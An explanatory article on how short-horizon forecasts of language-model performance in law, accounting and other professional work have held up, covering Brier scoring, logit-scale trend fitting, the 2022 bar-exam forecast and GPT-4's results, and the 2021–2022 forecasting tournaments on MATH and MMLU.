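# How short-horizon forecasts of language-model gains in professional work have held up

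## Short-horizon capability forecasts and how they are scored

A short-horizon forecast of AI capability is a dated prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, with an outcome that someone can check within about six months to five years. For example, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest on AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast was that the best system would solve 62% of Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, by the end of the year. The best score was 82%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

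Since 2021, experts, forecasting crowds, statisticians and company executives have made many short-horizon forecasts about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these forecasts concern skilled work such as law, medicine and software. How well they held up depends on how they were worded, what exactly they measured, and what a simpler method would have predicted.

### What makes a forecast checkable

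The Cybench forecast is for the share of tasks solved by the end of 2025. *Resolution* is forecasters' term for deciding the outcome by rules fixed in advance. This forecast's rule requires a score from "unguided" runs, in which nobody tells the model the intermediate steps.

Those rules need careful wording. Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, asks question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define their terms, name an authoritative source, and say what happens if that source stops publishing. It also uses a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant, given the question, could say definitely whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, while a question about whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings before 2050 passes.

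Many real predictions are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives a checkable prediction from 1977, that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The 1964 prediction can't be scored because the forecasters never said how accurate "reliable" was. "AI will transform legal work by 2027" has the same problem, because it doesn't say what counts as transforming legal work.

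Even careful scoring rules can fail. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion. The median forecaster gave that a 40% chance, but OpenAI then dropped the category from its framework, so the question could not be resolved. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

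Another example is MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) put the best score in June 2023 at 69.6%. A reader then pointed to a newer result of 84.3%, from GPT-4 with a tool for running code, and saw nothing in the related Metaculus question to exclude it. Someone replied that a comment from early 2022 had ruled out calculators, but that the restriction might never have been added to this particular question. Which score counts therefore depends on whether the restriction applied, a difference of nearly 15 points.

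### What people forecast

Most forecasts about professional work concern one of six quantities. All of them leave something out.

- An exam pass means that a model clears the mark set for human candidates. It leaves out most of the job, since lawyers and doctors rarely get a self-contained question with the relevant facts supplied.
- A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. It leaves out the mess around the tasks. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research: its problems come with clear feedback, and real research may involve millions of lines of code.
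- A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's work to a professional's. For GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, an expert ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, and Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard lists wins separately from wins plus ties. The figure leaves out how bad the losing work was. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that a model could do the whole job.
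- An automation rate is the share of projects that a model completes to a standard a paying client would accept. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses it for freelance projects such as architecture and animation, and Scale Labs, which helped build the test, takes a majority vote of three evaluators. It leaves out partial help: a nearly finished project counts as a failure.
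- Time saved is the difference between how long work takes with AI and without it. It leaves out the quality of the result, and nobody observes both versions of the same piece of work, so part of the figure is always an estimate. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a related forecast, of how much AI would speed up software research, came out behind pace mainly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the starting point.
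- An error rate is the share of answers with a given fault, such as an invented citation. It leaves out how much harm each error does and how easily a reader would catch it.

### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts are probabilities of a yes-or-no event, for instance "a 20% chance that a model passes this exam by June". The standard way to score them comes from weather forecasting. In its usual modern form the Brier score is

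$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the model passes the exam, the forecaster who said 20% gets (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and one who said 80% gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who says 50% to everything always gets 0.25, so 0.64 is a good deal worse than admitting ignorance. Over many questions the forecaster's score is the average.

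Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". The original scale therefore runs from 0 to 2, and the same two forecasts would score 1.28 and 0.08. Readers need to know which version a source uses before comparing scores.

Brier worried that forecasters would game the score by reporting something other than what they believed. Squaring the error removes that incentive. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

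The Brier score does not correct for question difficulty, so a forecaster who answers only easy questions can score very well. This became a problem for ForecastBench, which compares human forecasters with language models, once its participants were answering different sets of questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the project now adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question.

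### Misses in points, calibration and baselines

The simplest way to score a numerical forecast is to measure the distance between the median forecast and the outcome. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in public software projects, the median forecast was 88%, about 7 points above the actual best score of 80.9%.

A median doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, so careful forecasters also give a range. Forecasters are well calibrated if about ninety of every hundred 90% ranges they give contain the outcome. Likewise, things they call 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. In Brier's table of 85 rain forecasts, it rained about half the time when the forecast was between 80% and 100%, so those forecasters were badly overconfident. Steinhardt thinks most novices make a similar mistake by underestimating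 how wide a 95% interval has to be. One outcome outside a range proves little, though, and most AI forecasters have too few resolved forecasts for anyone to judge their calibration with confidence.

A *baseline forecast* is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a forecaster ought to beat. In Brier's example, it rained on three days out of ten. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, so they showed skill beyond the baseline.

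Simple rules often outperform human forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament on global risks with 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which have known outcomes. Individual forecasters did no better than rules that assumed no change or extended the existing trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that continued to change slowly.

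AI benchmark scores change quickly, so a forecast of "no change" is usually easy to beat. The best Cybench score at the time of the survey was 35%, so "no change" would have missed by 47 points. The forecasters did much better, missing by 20. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 55% when the survey opened, but OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 71.7%. A "no change" forecast from that higher score would have missed by 9 points, only slightly more than the forecasters' 7.

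### The S-shaped curve

A benchmark score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Progress on a benchmark therefore tends to follow an S: slow while models solve almost nothing, quick in the middle, slow again when only the hardest tasks remain. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve, also called a sigmoid:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the score and *x* is something that grows steadily, such as time. Solving for *x* gives the logit of the score:

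$$x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1, and 88% has a logit of 2. On the logit scale, the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, which a forecaster can extend and then convert back into percentages.

Suppose the best model scores 50% in year 4 and 73% in year 5. Extending those two points in both directions gives:

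| Year | Straight line through the scores | Straight line through the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 73% |
| 6 | 96% | 88% |
| 7 | 119% | 95% |

Whether forecasters fit a straight line or a sigmoid to benchmark scores makes little difference in the middle of the range, but near the ends the straight line gives impossible scores, below 0% or above 100%. One crude fix is to cut the line off at those limits, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried as an alternative to the sigmoid.

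Logits also change how the 2025 misses look. On Cybench the forecasters expected a rise from 35% to 62%, about 1.1 logits. On SWE-bench Verified they expected a rise from 71.7% to 88%, which is also about 1.1 logits. Models in fact gained 2.1 on Cybench and 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified. So the crowd expected roughly the same stride on both, and got double on one and half on the other. (Some respondents were still working from the older SWE-bench figure of 55%, so this is only a rough reading of what they had in mind.)

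Fitting the curve also requires assumptions about the lowest and highest possible scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, assumed a ceiling of 100% for both of these benchmarks. But Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the SWE-bench Verified questions are faulty, which would put the real ceiling lower. The floor can also be above zero, since random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits curves whose floor and ceiling can differ from 0% and 100%. No adjustment helps much when every model so far has scored zero, because those scores don't indicate when improvement will start.

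Quantities without a ceiling are even harder to forecast. The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits an exponential curve to this measure but notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks nearly the same, so the data cannot show when a plateau will come. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits sigmoids to METR's data and predicts a plateau in the near future. Later measurements do not fit that forecast well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest horizon at 80% success rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes when METR added one new model in May 2026.

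### Whose score, and which errors

Nearly all of these forecasts concern the best score that any system reaches, and an ordinary professional may get much less from the same model. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions), and it solved about 33% of the problems. The best public scaffold known to use that model reached 62.2%. The difference is due to *elicitation*, the effort people put into prompts, tools and surrounding software to get a model's best performance. Even an accurate forecast of the best score can therefore mislead a firm that plans to use the model out of the box.

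The model that holds the record is sometimes not for sale. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 set the record automation rate, 16.1%, and that this rate covers only 218 of 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish.

A score also does not show which tasks a model got wrong. Suppose a model checks 100 contracts and gets 80 right. It overlooks an amendment in 12 of the 20 failures and miscalculates a deadline in the other 8. A year later, its successor gets 90 right. All 10 remaining failures could be overlooked amendments, or only one could be, with the other nine being miscalculated deadlines. *Average accuracy*, the share of tasks in a set that a model gets right, is 90% in both cases, so a forecast of 90% would be correct in both. *Error persistence* is whether,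 and how often, later models still make a particular kind of error that today's models make. A lawyer deciding what to double-check needs to know how often the new model overlooks amendments, which average accuracy does not measure (a later section gives the mathematics).

### Which forecasts get scored

Forecasts with known outcomes are not a fair sample of the forecasts people make, because they leave out the vague ones. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* observes that most real-world forecasts are unclear about both the event and how likely the forecaster thinks it is. When Mellers, Tetlock, Zeckhauser and colleagues, in *Value of precision*, grouped the numbers in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into broader categories, like those conveyed by words such as "likely", accuracy consistently fell.

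Among the forecasts that remain, people remember the bold ones. Open Philanthropy complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of anecdotes, with one side listing predictions that look prescient and the other listing embarrassing failures. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters, and found that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while those who overreact to a signal predict them often and are occasionally right. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's warning that "forecaster of the year" awards could go to cranks.

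The best protection against cherry-picking is to publish a full list of predictions in advance and grade all of them. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, does this with its own predictions. Of the 69 graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong baseline because most of its predictions name specific, unlikely events, and predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well. That seems right, but it leaves the record without a baseline. The predictions are also graded by the people who made them, which matters most for partial hits. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits and five partial hits, so the success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 45% if each counts as half a hit.

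## The 2022 forecast that a language model would pass the bar exam

In most of the United States, people must pass a bar exam to practise law. Most states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions, called the Multistate Bar Examination. The other half come from six essay questions and two performance tests, in which candidates use a supplied file of facts and law to write a document such as a legal memo. About one candidate in five fails on the first attempt.

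In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, tested a closely related model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (often called GPT-3.5), on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. The model failed, but it came close enough that they, having worked on legal technology for two decades, thought it quite possible that a model would pass within 18 months. A newer model passed less than three months later.

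### A near miss

The exam's questions describe a fictional dispute, often with details that serve only to distract. In one public sample, a man sues a railroad after a train hits his car, and the candidate must decide whether a neighbour who didn't see the accident may testify that trains always sound their whistle at that crossing.

Bommarito and Katz gave the model an official practice exam 107 times, using seven kinds of prompt. Some prompts asked for a single answer, some for an answer with an explanation, and some for a best answer and a backup. The most successful prompt asked the model to rank its top three choices, though Bommarito and Katz couldn't say why this helped. They also retrained the model on 200 further questions, and all six retrained versions did worse than the original.

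With the best prompt and settings, GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Guessing would get 25%, and the average human candidate gets 68%. The multiple-choice part has no separate pass mark, but "GPT Takes the Bar Exam" estimated that 58% to 62% is enough in many states if the candidate does adequately on the rest. The right answer was among the model's top two choices 71% of the time, which the paper interpreted as a sign that the model knew more law than its score suggested.

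They also reported a passing rate in two of the seven subjects, evidence (63%) and torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence (62%). The model scored only 35% in criminal law. These subject scores deserve little weight because, with about 25 questions per subject, chance alone gives each score a standard error of around 10 percentage points. When the team later gave the same model a newer practice exam and averaged over several prompts, the model scored 45.7% in both evidence and torts and did not pass any subject.

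### The wording of the forecast

Bommarito and Katz wrote that it was "quite possible" that a language model would pass the bar exam "within the next 0-18 months", which meant by about the end of June 2024. They based this on the history of similar problems and on anecdotes about OpenAI's GPT-4, which had not yet been released, and Bloom, a family of openly available models. They didn't fit a curve or name the similar problems.

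The forecast has a date, which makes it better than most predictions about AI and law, but it doesn't clearly define the event or give a probability. The authors predicted a pass on the multiple-choice component in the abstract but wrote of passing "the Bar" in the conclusion. They called a pass "quite possible", which would earn a Brier score of 0.49 if it meant 30%, worse than a coin flip's 0.25, and a respectable 0.09 if it meant 70%.

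Three months later, when they knew the result, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2023) described their forecast as firmer than it had been. In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, they wrote that they had predicted a pass "would likely occur" in that window. They also said that the rate of improvement between earlier models had suggested it, a reason that doesn't appear in the original forecasting passage. Both changes make the forecast look better than the one they published.

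### GPT-4 passes the whole exam

After the December paper someone approached Katz to help test GPT-4 before its release, as Molander reports in *Just the Beginning*, an article from Katz's law school. The results came out with the model on March 14, 2023. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, and the team also tested it on the essays and performance tests from the July 2022 exam. On the exam's 400-point scale, the scores were:

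| Part | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Performance tests | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

GPT-4 scored above the pass mark everywhere that uses the exam, from 260 in states such as Alabama to 273 in Arizona. The forecast came true more than 15 months before its deadline on either reading of "pass".

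The forecasters tested GPT-4 themselves, and two of their co-authors worked at Casetext, a company launching a legal product built on GPT-4. The multiple-choice score is still solid. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024, journal version) reports that OpenAI checked the test questions against GPT-4's training data and found no overlap. Eric Martínez, an independent researcher, then repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6%.

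The score on the written half is less certain. A law professor and a practising attorney, who both co-wrote the paper, graded the answers against sample "good" answers that state bars publish. They fed the model one sub-question at a time, which improved its answers. Outside reviewers who graded blinded samples gave the same scores or higher. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objects that none of this follows the official procedure, in which trained graders use a detailed rubric and first practise on a common set of 30 essays.

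GPT-4 earned 157 points on multiple choice, so it needed 116 of the remaining 200 to pass in Arizona, the strictest state, and 103 to pass in Alabama. The authors gave its written answers 140. They would have had to overrate those answers by more than 24 points for GPT-4 to have failed in Arizona, which Martínez also thinks unlikely. The written answers did affect the result, because with ChatGPT's 97 points on that half, GPT-4 would have totaled 254 and failed everywhere.

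### The disputed 90th percentile

Most people heard the result reported as a ranking. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test-takers, and Katz and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that GPT-4's score was "approaching the 90th percentile" on a recent chart. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, so any ranking depends on which comparison group is chosen.

Martínez found that the 90th percentile fits an Illinois chart from a February exam. February is when people who failed in July try again, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers. He therefore tried three other groups. For July candidates he used another Illinois chart. For first-timers he assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average from official data and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. For people who had passed, he cut that curve off below 270, the most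 common pass mark. GPT-4's percentile falls with each step:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(His abstract gives 48th rather than 45th for the whole exam among those who passed. In his own conversion table 48th belongs to a score of 300, slightly more than GPT-4 got.)

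VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected his conclusion. But the February group is plainly the wrong one for a claim about typical candidates, and the "top 10%" claim no longer holds when the group is changed. The last row should be read more cautiously, because it depends on the bell-curve assumption and on essay grades that Martínez himself distrusts. It also compares GPT-4 with people who had no reason to aim much above the pass mark.

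Martínez's figures do not affect the forecast, because Bommarito and Katz predicted that a model would pass but did not predict its rank, and Martínez does not overturn GPT-4's pass. His figures matter to anyone who took "top 10%" as a measure of how GPT-4 compares with lawyers, especially on the written half, which he considers closer to a lawyer's daily work.

### How hard was the target?

The passing threshold was an easy target. GPT-3.5 scored 50% and needed about 60%. On the logit scale described in the previous section, that is a rise of 0.4, or a little over 0.5 after allowing for guessing. The people who forecast the 2025 benchmarks expected a rise of about 1.1 in a single year. A score near 50% is also on the steep part of the S-curve, where a given logit gain adds more percentage points. The forecast also allowed 18 months and counted any model from any company.

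Predicting a pass also says little about the expected score, since someone who expected the next model to get 61% and someone who expected 95% would both have predicted a pass. On the newer practice exam, average accuracy rose from 45.1% for GPT-3.5 to 75.7% for GPT-4, a gain of 1.3 logits. The forecast doesn't show whether Bommarito and Katz expected a gain of that size.

Still, the simple alternatives would have done worse. A forecast of no change would have been wrong, and a straight line through earlier scores probably would have been too. GPT-3, which Katz and colleagues date to 2020, scored 34.2% on the same exam, so GPT-3.5 gained 11 points in roughly two and a half years. At that pace, a model would reach 60% in about 2026. The true pace may have been faster, because OpenAI kept revising GPT-3 after 2020, and two points make a poor trend line anyway. The anecdotes about GPT-4 were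 probably better evidence than the trend, although a forecast based on talk about an unreleased model is partly a forecast of its release date.

Expert opinion at the time was not much help either. Katz told Molander that after the December paper people accepted that AI would eventually pass the multiple-choice part, but that "lots of folks" said it would never manage the essays. He was surprised when GPT-4 passed the performance test, and he and Bommarito hadn't expected GPT-3.5 to do as well as it did. But they had run the exam. Once they knew the score was 50%, the forecast took little foresight, but few other people had that number.

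### The accounting exam

In January 2023, *GPT as Knowledge Worker* (Bommarito, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023), by the same pair and two co-authors, used two tests to try GPT-3.5 on the exam for certified public accountants. The first was an official 40-question sample from Regulation, the section on tax and business law. The model got 14.4%. Most of those questions ask for a dollar amount, and it typically got between one and three of the 24 amounts right. The second test was 208 multiple-choice questions that the authors wrote, with no arithmetic. GPT-3.5 got 57.6% with its best prompt and averaged 55%, compared with 30% for an earlier GPT-3 model.

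This time they gave no date. They wrote that future models could transform knowledge work at least as much as search engines did around 2000, which is too vague to score.

Four months later, in May 2023, Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT4 Passes the CPA Exam, But It's Not Yet an Accountant* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had passed four major accounting exams with an average score of 85.1%. *Latest Version of ChatGPT Passed a Practice CPA Exam* (S.J. Steinhardt, 2023) reported that it scored 82% on the Regulation section, against 39% for GPT-3.5. These were multiple-choice questions from a different source, so the 82% can't be compared directly with the 14.4%. The researchers gave GPT-4 ten worked examples and tools such as a calculator. Without that help, it averaged about 70%.

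The accounting case shows that how close a model came to passing is a poor guide to when it will pass, unless the forecaster also knows why it is failing. Much of the shortfall behind the 14.4% score was arithmetic, which is easy to fix with a calculator. Someone who looked only at the score would have put a pass years away.

### A pass is not practice

Bommarito and Katz forecast how a model would do on the exam, not whether it could do a lawyer's job. When GPT-4 passed, they and their colleagues warned that it could still invent sources or misread facts and that people should check its work. Despite this warning, many readers concluded that it could do a lawyer's job.

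*ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (Chalkidis, 2023) reports an April 2023 test of the then-current ChatGPT model on LexGLUE, a benchmark of seven legal classification tasks, such as deciding which clauses in an online contract are unfair to consumers. On up to 1,000 examples of each task, ChatGPT averaged 49.0% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. Much smaller models trained specifically for these tasks averaged 78.9%. On the unfair-clause task, ChatGPT scored 41% and the smaller models 96%. Chalkidis concluded that nobody should expect ChatGPT to be adequate for such work out of the box.

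An early version of ChatGPT had scored 49.2% on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, coincidentally close to the score of about 49% in Chalkidis's test on sorting legal documents. The two measures differ, but that score was close to a pass on the exam and 30 points behind software that firms could already have used for the sorting. A near-passing exam score was therefore a poor guide to performance on routine legal work. Chalkidis tested GPT-3.5, not the GPT-4 model that passed the bar, and made little effort to improve the prompts, so his result doesn't show that GPT-4 would have failed at the same tasks.

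There are also reasons to expect such a gap with any model. Martínez points out that the Uniform Bar Exam tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practicing law doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. He adds that a model trained on a huge amount of text is in effect taking a closed-book exam with the book open. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, argues that people who equate legal work with producing text overlook why lawyers produce it and the expertise they need to do so. Mik also claims that language models can't perform complex reasoning at all. That is false of later models, but the point about legal work doesn't depend on it.

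Human candidates take the bar exam after at least seven years of higher education, and a pass is one piece of evidence among several. An employer can reasonably assume that someone who passes can also read a long file, ask a client what is missing and notice when a deadline is close, because those abilities tend to go together in people. In 2023, no one had shown that they go together in language models.

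## The 2021 and 2022 forecasting tournaments on academic and professional test scores

Bommarito and Katz gave neither a probability of passing nor an expected score. Two tournaments from about the same time asked forecasters for exact scores and how sure they were. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute reused some of his questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the tournament on global risks mentioned earlier. In both, forecasters underestimated how fast language models would improve.

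### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict the best score any model would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems without answer options, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school level up to professional law, medicine and accounting. Of the two vision benchmarks, one tests recognising what happens in a video and the other tests classifying images subtly altered to fool the model.

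Between 60 and 70 people took part. These were their median forecasts for the first deadline:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Ajeya Cotra notes in *Language models surprised us* (2023) that they thought even a score of 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely. Both vision results fell inside the intervals, and progress on altered images was slower than expected, so the forecasters didn't underestimate progress on every benchmark.

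The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. The record came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, and Cotra notes that Google published it one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%. If the paper had come out two days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high and a forecast of "no change" would have been more accurate. But timing doesn't explain the errors in the contest's longer forecasts. In 2021 the same crowd expected 21% by June 2023, when the record was 69.6%, and 52% by June 2025. The best score had already reached 94.8% by January 1, 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

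Steinhardt considered whether he had hired bad forecasters. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. However, he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a forecast of MATH in 2026 with no such limit. They gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be at least as high as the score actually reached in 2022. The software limit may have mattered more on MMLU. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if he had been free to widen it.

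The 2021 contest had no separate group of AI experts, so it could not show whether experts underestimated progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nonetheless credits Steinhardt's experiment with finding that both AI experts and superforecasters did. Steinhardt based his view of experts on his own surprise that anyone expected 52% by 2025, and on what *AI forecasting two years in* calls informal hallway conversations. He was probably right about his colleagues, but none of them had recorded a numerical forecast.

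### What the MMLU average hides

MMLU is the closest of these benchmarks to professional work, but professional law, medicine and accounting are only three of its 57 subjects. If every subject counts equally, a 20-point gain in each of the three would raise a model's average by about one point.

Scores also vary a lot between subjects. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model behind the 67.5% record, got 54.9% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, according to Steinhardt's July 2022 post *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. If all subjects are weighted equally, that implies about 74% on the rest. Minerva got 75% on the same 19 subjects. Even an exact forecast of the 67.5% average would have been about 13 points too high for Chinchilla on those 19 subjects. A lawyer or an accountant who relied on the average could have been just as wrong about their own field, with no way to tell from it whether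 the field's score was higher or lower.

### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, after an hour's work with his research group. His medians were 73% on MATH and 82% on MMLU, close to the Metaculus crowd's. Hypermind's medians that month were 64.1% and 72.5%. The outcomes were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU a year ahead was hard to defend even when it was made. It was below the score of about 74.2% that Steinhardt had calculated existing methods could already reach by combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva. One person who entered both tournaments later wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

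Still, most forecasters had raised their forecasts substantially in a year. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in the 2025 survey described earlier was close to the outcome on most benchmarks.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were specialists in AI or one of the other risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups of their own type. The organisers then merged superforecaster groups with expert groups, and everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

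The Forecasting Research Institute later reported the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The last row is about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
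| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these percentages presumably mean the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the experts did fairly well. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will give less than 25% to one outcome in four, and 43.5% puts the result close to their median forecast. The superforecasters did worse, with all three results in about the top fifth of their probability distributions. These misses are not entirely independent, because the same few models drove progress on all three tests.

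The experts may also have been better informed. *AI forecasting two years in* suggests that they had heard about Minerva's new MATH score in time and that many superforecasters had not. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above that score. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later rounds, but these remained below the experts' forecasts. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning against underestimating progress.

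### Simple rules and the 38 questions

Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the experts' advantage did not hold overall. Neither group did better than the simple rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

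The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI, and forecasters often expected too much change on those other topics. For example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million, so a forecast of almost nothing would have beaten both. On MATH, by contrast, a forecast of no change from Minerva's 50.3% was 19 points too low by the following June. An average over such different questions depends mostly on how many of each kind the organisers asked, so it doesn't show that people forecast AI no better than a simple extrapolation would.

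Steinhardt's figures allow a small comparison of forecasters with a simple trend on AI questions alone. Extending past progress in a straight line from June 2022 gave forecasts for June 2023 of 85% on MATH, 15 points too high, and about 82% on MMLU, 4 points too low. Hypermind's median forecasts were too low by 5 and 14 points, respectively. Steinhardt's own forecasts missed by 3 and 4 points, so across these two questions a person who knew the field did beat the trend. Two questions are too few to show that this would happen regularly.

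### Why the forecasts were too low

Some of Cotra's readers blamed the misses on experts who fail to appreciate rapid growth. A more specific version is that forecasters extend a straight line when scores really follow an S-curve. The 2021 forecasts for MATH make it possible to check this, using the logit scale on which an S-curve becomes straight:

| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Logit | Actual record | Logit |
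|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | | | 6.9% | −2.6 |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.9 | 50.3% | 0.0 |
| June 2023 | 21% | −1.3 | 69.6% | 0.8 |
| June 2024 | 31% | −0.8 | | |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.1 | 94.8% (by January) | 2.9 |

The forecasts accelerate in percentage points but rise by a fairly steady 0.5 to 0.9 logits a year, so the crowd was in effect forecasting an S-curve. It underestimated the speed of progress on MATH, where scores rose by 2.6 logits in the first year, about four times what it expected. The shape of the curve can't explain the misses on MMLU either, because scores there were in the middle of the range, where a straight line and an S-curve give similar forecasts.

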